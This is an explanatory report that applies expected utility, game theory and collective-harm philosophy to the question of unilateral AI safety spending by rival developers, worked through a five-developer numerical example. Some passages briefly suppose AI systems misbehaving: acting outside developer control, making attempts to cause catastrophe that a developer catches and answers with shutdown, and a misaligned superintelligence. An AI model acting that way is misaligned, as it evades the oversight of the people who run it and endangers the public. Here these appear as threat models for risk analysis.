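# Unilateral safety investment by AI developers under shared risk: expected utility and collective action

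## The question, and the terms it needs

Several companies build general-purpose AI systems, and each adds to a shared risk. One of their systems might help someone make a biological weapon, or might act outside its developer's control, and the harm would reach far beyond that developer's customers. Each company can spend money to make such a catastrophe less likely. Unilateral safety investment is spending of this kind that one developer undertakes with no assurance that its rivals will do the same. That developer pays the whole cost, but everyone benefits, including its rivals. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their advanced models during 2025, and found that most risk management was still voluntary.

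Should an AI developer pay for safety when its rivals may not? The argument against paying is that the developer accounts for only a small share of the danger. Its spending leaves its rivals' systems as risky as before, and rivals that don't spend may release sooner and take its customers. The argument for paying is that a catastrophe could cost so much that even a slight reduction in its probability is worth more than the safety budget, and a developer may be able to achieve that reduction on its own.

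People on both sides can accept the same rule for deciding under uncertainty. They reach opposite verdicts because they put different things into it.

### Expected utility

The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility: the value of each possible outcome of an act, weighted by its probability and summed. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an act A is

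EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent chooses A, and U(o) is a number for how good o is.

The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5, while leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes rank in the same order, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home.

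Like the umbrella, a safety budget is a certain, modest cost that guards against an uncertain, larger harm. Whether it is worth spending depends on how much worse a catastrophe would be than the expense, and on how much the spending reduces the probability of one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, but lists four main challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Imprecise probabilities are an obvious difficulty here because no one has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. Any estimate of the danger is therefore partly a judgement.

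### Games and public goods

Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, but rival developers make their own choices, and the result of investing in safety depends partly on what they choose. Game theory is the study of situations like this.

A dominant choice is one that is better for a player whatever the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with a soldier at the Battle of Delium. If the line is going to hold, it will probably hold without him, and he only risks his life by staying. If the line is going to break, staying is even more dangerous and just as useless. Running is therefore his dominant choice. Every soldier can reason the same way, and if they all run, the army loses a battle that each of them wanted to win.

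A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two players each pick one of two options without consulting each other. If both pick the first, they get 10 each. If both pick the second, they get 1 each, and if they differ, they get nothing. Both matching pairs are equilibria, because a player who switches alone drops to 0. So an equilibrium can leave every player worse off than they need to be.

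The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which not cooperating is dominant, even though every player would rather everyone cooperated than no one did. In the usual story, the police hold two partners in a robbery and offer each a deal for confessing. Cooperating here means staying silent. The prison terms below come from the current edition of *Game Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the letters are the standard names for the four payoffs.

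| One prisoner's choice | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | R, "reward": two years | S, "sucker": ten years |
| Confess | T, "temptation": no prison | P, "punishment": five years |

Confession is dominant because each prisoner serves no time instead of two years if the other stays silent, and five years instead of ten if the other confesses. Yet if both confess, they serve five years each instead of the two they would serve if both stayed silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the order of payoffs that produces this result as T > R > P > S. Talking beforehand does not help unless the prisoners can enforce their agreement, because a prisoner who trusts the other to stay silent still does better by confessing.

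For AI developers, cooperating would mean paying for safety, and T would be the payoff to a developer that does not pay while its rivals do. Whether their payoffs fall in the order T, R, P, S depends on costs and losses, so a shared danger alone does not establish that order.

The developers would be paying for a public good. Definitions vary, but a good is usually called public if it is hard to keep others from benefiting from it and one person's use leaves no less for the rest. Street lighting is an example. A lower probability of a catastrophe that would harm everyone also qualifies, because a developer cannot reserve the added safety for itself, and one person's protection does not reduce anyone else's.

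People are tempted to free ride on goods like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* sets out the reasoning: if others produce the good, I will have it without contributing; if they do not, my contribution will not produce it; so either way I do better to keep my money. Economists study this temptation with a simple laboratory game. The experimenter gives five players $10 each, triples whatever they contribute, and divides the result equally among all five. A player who contributes $10 gets back $6 of the resulting $30 and is $4 worse off, while each of the other four gains $6. Keeping the money is therefore dominant, meaning that it leaves a player better off whatever the others do. But each player finishes with $30 if everyone contributes and with $10 if no one does.

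Not every free-rider problem is a prisoner's dilemma, in which holding back is dominant, meaning that it is each player's best choice whatever the others do. A resident of a well-policed city may gain by dodging the tax that pays for the police, but in a city with no police, the same resident may gain by joining a neighbourhood patrol. Holding back is not dominant in this case, because contributing is worthwhile when few others contribute.

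### Origins

David Hume described the problem in 1739–40. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand cannot, because each will try to shift the burden to the others. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, formulated the prisoner's dilemma mathematically in 1950. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) made free riding a central topic of social science. In a passage quoted by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, Olson held that "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests", except under coercion or in quite small groups. The exception for small groups matters for an industry with a handful of leading developers. Garrett Hardin's 1968 article on the tragedy of the commons describes herdsmen who each add cattle to an open pasture because each keeps the income from an extra animal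 and bears only a fraction of the damage.

Moral philosophers have studied a related problem. "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", a 1975 paper by Jonathan Glover, examines the common excuse in its title, and Derek Parfit took up the subject in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of Parfit's cases, as Nefsky presents it in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, ten thousand people can each add a pint of water to a cart bound for ten thousand men suffering from thirst. Each pint gives each man about one extra drop.

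Parfit's problem differs from Olson's because the people who give the water are not the people who will drink it. Olson's contributors would benefit from the good, but they hold back because their own share of the benefit is less than their cost. Parfit's donors could be wholly unselfish and still wonder whether one pint makes any difference. Nefsky notes that the two kinds of case overlap but are not the same. A developer can face either difficulty. It may be sure that its safeguards reduce the danger and still lose money by paying for them, or it may care about everyone and doubt that its contribution changes anything.

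### Payoffs, and what the framings leave open

The payoffs in a game with uncertain outcomes are already expected utilities, so expected utility and game theory don't give competing answers about whether a developer should pay for safety work. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a fugitive must cross one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits at one of them. At one bridge, falling rocks kill 10% of those who cross. If escape counts as 1 and death as 0, a fugitive who takes that bridge while the pursuer waits elsewhere has a payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This payoff accounts for the chance of a rockfall before the fugitive reasons about where the pursuer will be. In a game between AI developers, each payoff likewise includes the cost of any safety work and the loss from a catastrophe, weighted by the probability of a catastrophe given what all the developers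 have chosen.

The payoffs depend first on whose losses the developer counts. The social loss is the total harm a catastrophe does to everyone. The private stake is the loss to the deciding developer, as that developer values it. Neither theory requires a player to be selfish, since a utility function represents everything the player cares about, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A developer that counts the full social loss therefore has different payoffs from one that counts only its private stake, and may be playing a different game in the same market.

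Unselfish people can still face a prisoner's dilemma. The encyclopedia gives the example of two saints, one devoted to the hungry children of Calcutta and the other to those of Bogotá. An aid agency's rules reward each saint for naming her own city, although both cities would do better if each saint named the other's. Two developers could be in a similar position if each sincerely believed that the world would be safer with itself in the lead.

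Unlike the weather in the walker's decision, rivals may also react to a developer's choice. The shared risk is the probability that at least one developer causes a catastrophe that harms everyone. The marginal effect of a developer's choice is the change it makes in that risk, with the other developers' choices held fixed. Holding them fixed is reasonable if rivals have already decided or will never learn of the developer's choice, but it is misleading if they will see it and react.

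If rivals reason much as the developer does, its decision may also be evidence of theirs, even when it has no influence on them. Decision theorists disagree about whether such evidence should affect the choice. Evidential decision theory counts it, because it weights each outcome by its probability given that one performs the act. Causal decision theory considers only what the act would bring about. The two theories agree in ordinary cases, where the act gives no information about circumstances it does not affect.

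Finally, we need to specify the decision being made. A developer may be choosing whether to pay for one safeguard on one model, or it may be choosing a rule for all its future models, in which case both the costs and the reductions in risk accumulate. Someone advising the whole industry is choosing a policy for every developer at once. Running can be the better act for the soldier at Delium, even though a rule that every soldier should run would be disastrous for the army.

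### Three kinds of safety investment

"Safety investment" covers several activities, and the arguments for and against paying apply to them unequally.

Own safeguards are safety work that lowers only the risk from the developer that pays for it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These safeguards work even if no rival copies them, but they do not change rivals' systems. The complaint that one developer can reduce only a small share of the danger therefore applies most to own safeguards.

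Shareable safety research is safety work whose results every developer can use, such as a published method for detecting dangerous abilities in a model before release. It can lower the risk from all developers at once, so it is a much weaker objection that the developer funding it accounts for only a small share of the danger. But it lowers the risk from rivals only if they adopt the results, and a rival that expects to read them for free has a reason not to fund such work itself.

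Delay means slowing or stopping development or release until safety work catches up. The other two kinds mostly use money and staff, while delay loses the developer revenue and market position. It is the kind most open to the objection that rivals will undercut the careful developer. Customers and engineers may move to a faster competitor, which may then take greater risks than before. Displacement is a rise in rivals' risk caused by one developer's restraint. A developer's own safeguards can also cause displacement if they make its product slower or more expensive, but the developer can often add them without leaving the market.

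### An example with five developers

This report uses an invented case to compare the arguments on the same figures. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic simple, and none is an estimate.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Number of developers | 5 |
| Each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe | 2%, independent of the others |
| Cost of own safeguards | $1 billion for each developer that adopts them |
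| Effect of own safeguards | The payer's chance falls by half, from 2% to 1% |
| Social loss | $10 trillion |
| Private stake | $50 billion |

"Independent" means that whether one developer causes a catastrophe gives no information about whether another will. That would be false if all five relied on the same flawed technique. The $1 billion covers only the safeguards, not any sales lost to rivals, and the 2% for each of the other developers stays the same unless that developer also pays for safeguards. The private stake is one two-hundredth of the social loss and represents whatever the developer itself would lose, such as the value of the company, plus any weight it gives to harm suffered by others.

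The example also treats dollars as units of utility. Daniel Bernoulli explained in 1738 why they are not. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, but a pauper cannot, because each additional ducat matters less to someone who already has many. Similarly, a company with large reserves can absorb a $1 billion expense that would ruin a smaller one, so the smaller company loses more utility by paying for safeguards than the table shows.

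## How one developer's risk adds to the total

Adding up the developers' separate chances of causing a catastrophe slightly overstates the shared risk. In the five-developer example, five chances of 2% add up to 10%, but that sum double-counts cases in which two developers each cause a catastrophe. It is easier to start from the probability that nothing goes wrong. Each developer has a 98% chance of not causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the probability that none of the five causes one is 0.98⁵, or 90.39%. The shared risk is the remaining 9.61%.

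### The formula and the value of one payment

Write p_i for the probability that developer i causes a catastrophe. For n independent developers,

shared risk = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

or, for short, 1 − Π(1 − p_i), where Π means that the terms are multiplied together.

Now suppose developer i pays for its own safeguards and its risk falls by an amount d. Only one term in the product changes, from (1 − p_i) to (1 − p_i + d). The product therefore rises by d times all the other terms, and the shared risk falls by the same amount:

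marginal effect = d × Π(1 − p_j), taken over every developer j except i

The developer's improvement makes a difference only if no other developer causes a catastrophe. In the example, d is one percentage point, and the probability that none of the other four causes a catastrophe is 0.98⁴, or 92.24%. The safeguards therefore lower the shared risk by 0.92 percentage points, from 9.61% to 8.69%. With a social loss of $10 trillion, each percentage point of risk adds $100 billion to the expected loss, so spending $1 billion on the safeguards reduces that loss by about $92 billion.

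One developer's payment for safeguards lowers the shared risk by about the same amount whether or not its rivals also pay. If the other four had already installed safeguards, the payment would lower the risk by 0.96 points instead of 0.92, bringing it to 4.90%. But even if one developer made its own systems perfectly safe, four rivals without safeguards would still leave a shared risk of 7.76%.

The effect of the safeguards is the least certain number in the calculation. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast AI development should go, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. But in this example, even a small reduction would be enough. The safeguards cost $1 billion, one ten-thousandth of the social loss, so they are worth their cost to society if they lower the developer's own risk from 2% to just under 1.99%.

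A single probability for each developer also leaves out how risk builds up over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing companies, any of which can cause a catastrophe that destroys what all of them have at stake. It uses the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has happened yet. Unlike probabilities, hazards can be added across months and companies. A total hazard of H gives a catastrophe with probability 1 − e^(−H), so a hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, or a probability of about 11%. The product formula is the same rule in another form. A 2% risk corresponds to a hazard of 0.0202, five of these add up to 0.101, and 1 − e^(−0.101) is again 9.61%.

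Counting risk by the month matters most for delay, because waiting does not automatically reduce a developer's risk. Gan counts two risks separately: the risk from having a model of a given ability in use, which grows every month, and the risk from training a stronger model, which grows with every advance. A developer that slows down spends more months at each level of ability and so accumulates more of the first risk. In Gan's risk model, delay still lowers the total because safety research continues in the meantime and makes every later level less dangerous. If that research produced nothing, delay would make a catastrophe more likely.

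### Catastrophes that would happen anyway

One developer's safeguards reduced the shared risk so much in the example because the other four would probably avoid a catastrophe. Suppose instead that three developers each have an 80% chance of causing one. The shared risk is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. If one developer halves its own risk to 40%, the shared risk falls only to 97.6%. The other two both avoid a catastrophe in only 4% of cases, so cutting one developer's risk by 40 points lowers the shared risk by only 1.6 points. The catastrophe is overdetermined, meaning that it has more than one sufficient cause and removing one of them usually changes nothing.

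The payment may still be worthwhile. A fall of 1.6 percentage points is larger than the 0.92 points in the five-developer example, and at a social loss of $10 trillion it is worth $160 billion. Whether the developer should pay depends on the cost of cutting its risk from 80% to 40%, which may be far more than $1 billion.

Overdetermination makes the effect of each developer's improvement depend much more on what the others do. If a second developer also halves its risk, the total falls by a further 4.8 points, and a third takes off another 14.4, leaving 78.4%. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, found a similar pattern in a model of firms protecting themselves against a danger that depends on what other firms do. Their first case was airline security. In some situations, a firm's incentive to invest approaches zero as the number of unprotected firms grows. A developer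 that believes everyone's risk is very high can therefore expect a smaller share of its own risk reduction to reach the total than if it believed the risks were low, and it has more to gain from an agreement that binds everyone.

### Common causes and shared fixes

The risks of different developers are unlikely to be independent, because the developers train similar systems by similar methods. In the extreme case, each developer's 2% risk is the chance that a technique all five use has a flaw that would make every one of their systems cause a catastrophe. The shared risk is then 2% instead of 9.61%, because either all five systems fail or none do. But one developer's safeguards no longer reduce the shared risk, because even if they protected its own system from the flaw, the other four would still fail.

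A mixture of shared and independent risk is more plausible. Suppose each developer has a 1% risk from the common flaw and a separate 1% risk of its own, and safeguards halve only the separate risk. The payment still helps, but about half as much as it would if all the risks were independent.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race to build a new technology, and compares independent risks with a case in which only the winner can cause a disaster. In that case, the total risk is the average of the developers' risks, weighted by each one's chance of winning. A developer's safeguards matter only if it wins, so if five developers are equally likely to win, a reduction in one developer's risk lowers the total by a fifth as much.

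| How the five risks combine | Shared risk if nobody pays | Shared risk if one developer pays for own safeguards | Value of the fall to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.61% | 8.69% | $92 billion |
| Half common flaw, half separate | 5.85% | 5.38% | $48 billion |
| Only the winner can cause a catastrophe | 2.00% | 1.80% | $20 billion |
| One common flaw | 2.00% | 2.00% | Nothing |

In three of the four rows, the $1 billion payment brings society benefits worth many times its cost. This changes only when a single flaw accounts for all or nearly all of the danger.

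Risks can also depend on one another because people learn from failures. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the claim that a system is safe, applies the product formula to the many AI systems that one developer may run, but calls this naive because the developer may notice a failed attempt to cause a catastrophe and react to it. In the extreme case, the developer shuts down all its systems after the first clear attempt, and a catastrophe occurs only if an attempt succeeds before any attempt is caught. If one attempt in ten would succeed and the developer would catch the other nine, the first attempt leads to either a catastrophe or a shutdown, so the risk cannot exceed 10%, however many systems are running. The same could hold between companies, but only if they tell each other about near misses and act on what they hear.

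Shareable safety work includes near-miss reports and published research. Published research can reduce the shared risk far more than a developer's own safeguards. Suppose, in the independent case, that the $1 billion paid for a method that halved the risk of all five developers. The shared risk would fall from 9.61% to 4.90%, a reduction worth about $471 billion. Research could also help against a common flaw, because every developer could apply the remedy, whereas a developer's own safeguards are useless in that case.

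If only two of the four rivals adopted the method, the shared risk would still be 6.81%. Some research might make rivals more dangerous. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that better interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could improve oversight but also help people build more sophisticated and riskier applications. In the formula, such research lowers some of the p_j and may raise others.

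### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule it equals the largest.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the three rules with a city's defences. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, each builder's effort adds to it. If attackers will come over the lowest stretch, only the builder of that stretch affects the outcome. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, work on the others is wasted.

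Independent accident risks fit the summation rule most closely, since the hazards add up and any developer's improvement lowers the total. In Varian's model, when efforts add up, the person with the highest benefit-cost ratio does all the work and everyone else free rides. AI developers cannot leave the work to one company, however, because no company can install safeguards in a rival's systems.

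Deliberate misuse can follow the weakest-link rule. Someone who wants help with a weapon may try every model that is capable enough, and needs only one that complies, so the public is about as safe as the least guarded of those models allows. Under this rule, the developer with the worst safeguards can make a large difference by improving them, but a developer whose safeguards are already better than a rival's adds no public protection by improving them further. Blomquist and colleagues apply the weakest-link idea more widely, to basic safety measures and monitoring wherever AI is developed or used. They compare these with disease surveillance, since an outbreak can start in one country and spread to the rest. Accidents are not strictly a weakest-link problem, however, because even a careful developer's remaining risk adds to the total.

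The best-shot rule fits fundamental research. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified. Once someone finds a method that works and publishes it, everyone can use it, and a second, inferior method adds little. It is therefore efficient for only the developers with the lowest research costs to fund it.

Hirshleifer showed that people contribute too little under all three rules, but the shortfall tends to be much smaller under the weakest-link rule and larger under the best-shot rule. Someone who contributes too little under the weakest-link rule loses protection too, because nobody else's effort can make up for it. The temptation to free ride is stronger under the best-shot rule because each person can hope that another will do the work, a situation known as the volunteer's dilemma. Harrison and Hirshleifer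 (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions in laboratory games and found strong support for them.

AI developers are therefore most tempted to wait when research is shareable, even though a single payment can achieve the most there. Under the weakest-link rule in Varian's model, when participants differ, the one with the least to gain per unit of cost sets the level of protection for everyone, and that level tends to fall as more participants join. Adding developers would then weaken protection against misuse, even if most of them were careful.

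### The dispute over "marginal risk"

In AI policy, "marginal risk" usually means the danger that one more model adds to what already exists. For open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers assess this risk by comparing a new model with the tools and models people can already use. Under this test, a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are cheap and easy to get elsewhere. The reasoning is sound for a single attacker who already has an equally helpful model, since a second one would change little.

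The AI researcher David Krueger attacked the idea in a 2026 post, *Marginal risk is BS*, calling it another excuse to keep building dangerous systems. He compares AI developers to a laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. He argues that nobody would find this acceptable just because a second laboratory was equally careless. Krueger grants that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but doubts that most people would accept it from someone who puts everyone's life at risk.

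When risks are small and independent, other people's recklessness barely reduces the effect of one's own care. By the product formula, fixing the laboratory's security in this case would lower the monthly risk by one percentage point if it were the only laboratory, and by 0.99 points if there were a second careless one. Others' recklessness provides an arithmetical excuse for carelessness only when the harm would probably happen anyway, and then every participant has the same excuse, including those who together make the harm so likely.

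Krueger also argues that each developer's share of the risk is not small. He counts between three and ten leading AI developers, so dividing the risk equally gives each one between a tenth and a third of the total. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, he doubts that a third or a tenth of it would be acceptable. In the five-developer example, one developer's departure would lower the shared risk by 1.84 percentage points, or about 19% of the total, close to the one-fifth that equal division gives.

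Another objection is that a developer can pass a test of marginal risk by splitting the same progress into smaller releases, since each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If the limit were an added risk of 0.1 points per release, ten releases could add a full point without breaking it. The total grows faster when several developers do this at once. In Krueger's example, ten companies each add 1% in a month, for a total of 10%. He suggests that a limit on the rate of increase would make more sense for a single developer, but says he has not seen anyone propose one. He also objects more broadly that developers who rely on marginal risk make it their policy to accept what others do, when they should be agreeing not to build systems with unacceptable risks.

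A commenter disputed the division into thirds or tenths with a counterexample. In it, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligence capable of killing everyone, and each has only a 10% chance of aligning its system well enough to prevent that. Whichever developer succeeds first decides the outcome, because a well-aligned system would prevent dangerous ones from arising later. The chance that at least one developer builds such a system is 99.2%, and the first system has a 90% chance of being misaligned, so the risk of catastrophe is 89.28%. With two developers, the figures are 96% and 86.4%. The third developer therefore adds only 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total.

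Krueger replied that he had already called his calculation naive, and agreed that it was too naive. He accepted that the harm is overdetermined when there are several dangerous developers, and that his simple division is more accurate when the risks are small. He added that each developer's share is smaller still if they all use similar technology, because their risks then have common causes. But he also noted that having more developers may intensify competition and so lead all of them to take more risks.

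In the counterexample, a developer adds little to the total risk by joining the race, but the same assumptions make its safety work very valuable. Suppose one of the three developers halves the chance that its system is misaligned, from 90% to 45%. It is first in a third of the cases where anyone succeeds, so the total risk falls from 89.28% to 74.4%. This drop of almost 15 points is about five times what the developer would achieve by leaving the race.

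Another commenter objected that developers work on advanced AI because they believe their own participation improves the odds of a good future, and that nobody justifies the work by saying it adds only a little risk. Krueger answered that he was criticising the use of marginal risk as an accepted concept in policy, not the reasons that particular people give for their work.

The claim to improve the odds can be correct under the first commenter's assumptions. If two developers' systems each have a 10% chance of being aligned, adding a third developer lowers the total risk when its own system's chance is above about 19%. This calculation assumes that the other two developers don't change their behaviour, so it leaves out any extra haste the newcomer causes. It also assumes that the first aligned system ends the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects that assumption, arguing that AI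 poses several independent catastrophic risks, some of which could arise long after the first artificial general intelligence exists.

If the danger continues in this way, every developer's systems keep adding to the shared risk, so even an unusually careful newcomer raises the total unless it also makes its rivals safer. In the five-developer example, a sixth developer with a risk of only 1% would raise the shared risk from 9.61% to 10.51%. To cancel that increase, its safety research would have to lower each of the other five developers' risks from 2% to about 1.8%.

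## When a single contribution seems too small to matter

In the five-developer example, one developer's safeguards lower the shared risk by 0.92 percentage points, so that developer cannot say that its choice makes no difference. Moral philosophers have concentrated on harder cases, in which thousands or millions of people together cause a harm, or fail to prevent one, and the result would apparently be the same if any one of them acted differently. Each person can then argue that they have no reason to do so. Nefsky calls the task of explaining what is wrong with this argument the Problem of Collective Harm. A developer relies on the same argument when it dismisses its own part in the danger as negligible.

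### Parfit's five mistakes

The chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* discusses errors people make when they work out what their own acts achieve. One mistake is the share-of-the-total view, on which each member of a group gets credit for an equal share of what the group does. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gives a short version of Parfit's objection. Five people together save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. On the share-of-the-total view, each rescuer gets credit for five lives. Suppose one of the five could leave and save someone else who will otherwise die. The view implies that she should stay, because five lives are more than one. But if she leaves, the other four still save the 25, and 26 people live instead of 25.

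Dividing the total risk equally among the leading AI developers, as David Krueger does, has the same weakness when several developers are each likely to cause the harm on their own. If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, each one's share of the total risk is 33 percentage points, but if one left, the total would fall by only 3.2 points.

Parfit describes four other mistakes. People consider only the effects of their own act and ignore the combined effects of a set of acts. They also ignore small chances, small effects, and effects that nobody can perceive.

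The mistake of ignoring small chances matters most for a safety budget. Parfit discusses it using the example of voting; the figures here are invented. Suppose one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a national election, and the better candidate would make each of 200 million citizens better off by $100. The total benefit is $20 billion, so the vote's expected value to all citizens combined is $200. That may well be worth an hour of the voter's time, even though the vote will almost certainly change nothing.

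### The threshold argument

Peter Singer in 1980, Alastair Norcross in 2004 and Kagan in 2011 applied this reasoning to factory-farmed chicken. If one customer doesn't buy a chicken, the supermarket will not order fewer birds, so the customer may conclude that buying one harms no animal.

Kagan imagines a butcher who buys chickens in crates of 25. The butcher does not notice whether he has sold 7, 13 or 23, but once he has sold 25 he orders another crate, and the farm raises and kills 25 more birds. So 24 purchases in every 25 have no effect, and the remaining one has a large effect. A customer with no idea how many birds the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of setting off an order:

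expected effect = 1/25 × 25 birds = 1 bird

Kagan assumes that a factory-farmed bird suffers more than the customer gains by eating it instead of a vegetarian meal. On that assumption, buying the bird has negative expected utility, even though the purchase probably causes no additional suffering.

The size of the crate makes no difference to this result. If the butcher orders T birds after every T sales, each sale has a 1 in T chance of triggering an order for T birds, so its expected effect is still one bird. Norcross supposes that the industry responds only when 10,000 people give up chicken, each of whom would have eaten 25 birds a year. Each person who gives it up then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year, so the expected number spared is 25 a year. Singer likewise considers a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 birds as good as the certainty of saving ten.

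Kagan then corrects a simplification in the story. Suppose 67 customers buy a chicken in one day. The butcher orders two crates, and he would have ordered two if any one of those customers had stayed away. This is true even of the fiftieth customer, because the next one would have set off the second order instead. But if exactly 50 customers buy, the butcher would not have ordered the second crate without every one of them, and all 50 purchases are pivotal. A pivotal contribution is one without which the group would not have crossed a harmful threshold. What matters is therefore the day's total and not the customer's place in the queue:

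expected effect = T × (probability that the number of other buyers is one short of a multiple of T)

The expected harm is one bird only if the probability that a purchase triggers an order is 1/T. This requires the customer to consider every position of the total relative to the threshold equally likely, an assumption Kagan states openly. In his illustration, the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption phone a customer with reliable news that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. A 67th purchase cannot trigger an order, so its expected harm is zero, and Kagan accepts that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, has no objection to it.

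Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, show how far the verdict depends on the customer's beliefs. They adapt a fanciful case from Norcross, in which a restaurant tortures and kills one puppy for every ten orders of a chocolate mousse. A customer should refuse the mousse if

(probability that her order sets off the torture) × (harm to the puppy) > (what she gains by eating the mousse instead of a harmless dessert)

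The harm must be more than ten times her gain if the probability is one in ten, and more than a thousand times her gain if it is one in a thousand. Aylsworth and Pham conclude that the threshold argument cannot tell people in general what to do. This is less damaging to the argument than it sounds, because every judgement based on expected utility depends on probabilities.

### Buffers

The more damaging criticism is that people often know something about where the threshold lies. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, gives the example of Richard, who sells paper T-shirts. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of each month, and for years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000. His neighbour takes the leftovers and burns them in a stove. If Richard sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month.

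Crossing the threshold would add 5,000 shirts, but a customer who knows Richard's sales history knows that this month's total will almost certainly be far below 18,000. If the chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt is one in a billion, the expected effect of one purchase is 5,000 divided by a billion, or 0.000005 shirts. The reasoning about chickens implies an expected effect of about one shirt.

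Richard's surplus stock is a buffer, slack that absorbs small changes in demand before they affect production. Budolfson argues that the meat trade has buffers at every stage. Wholesalers and supermarkets, for example, sell out-of-date meat to makers of dog food and animal feed. A buffer need not be large if it is reliable, just as a modest but certain lead for one candidate makes a single vote extremely unlikely to decide an election. Budolfson adds that even a purchase that did affect prices might barely change production. American ranchers base the size of their herds mainly on their land, finances and feed costs, so a one-cent change in the price of cattle would hardly alter the number they raise.

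Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them. A purchase is less likely to cross one, but has a larger effect if it does. Ranchers who ignore a small fall in price this year will still have less money for cattle next year, and lower profits may discourage newcomers from starting. Hedden points out that the threshold and the usual sales are given in the T-shirt example, whereas shoppers know only that buffers of some kind exist. He doubts that even industry experts could locate the thresholds for the number of animals raised over the long run.

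The argument can fail even when a shopper knows neither the threshold nor the level of demand. If producers deliberately keep their stocks well above what they expect to sell, the shopper could still expect the two to be far apart. Hedden thinks this is unlikely in farming, where many producers act independently and none controls the total. It is more likely when a single organisation sets the margin, as Richard does.

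Buffers also give confidence only if other people's behaviour is predictable. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes this point in his blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020). When a social movement is urging people to give up factory-farmed meat, someone considering this for moral reasons should be unsure how many others will soon do the same.

Budolfson is right about the logic, and Hedden concedes that nothing guarantees an expected effect equal to the average effect. Neither of them measures how far it falls below the average in a real market, which is an empirical question. But a contribution may matter even if its expected effect is well below the average. Hedden notes that if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of 100 chicken dinners, buying a chicken is wrong even if it adds only about 0.01 birds to production. Similarly, in the five-developer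 example, safeguards that cost $1 billion reduce the expected social loss by about $92 billion, so they would be worth buying for society even if something offset 98% of their effect.

### Harms without a sharp threshold

In one of Parfit's cases, which Kagan adapts, a thousand people each control a switch on a torture machine. Each switch adds so little current that the victim cannot feel the difference between, say, 777 switches and 778, but when all thousand are on, the victim is in agony. If no single switch makes the pain worse, no switch is pivotal, and the expected harm of flipping one is zero rather than small.

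Kagan denies that such a case is possible. If we asked the victim at every setting whether it hurts, the answer would be "no" with all the switches off and "yes" with all of them on. If each setting felt the same as the one before, the answer could never change, so at least one switch must change how the victim feels. Nobody knows which one, so the threshold argument applies again.

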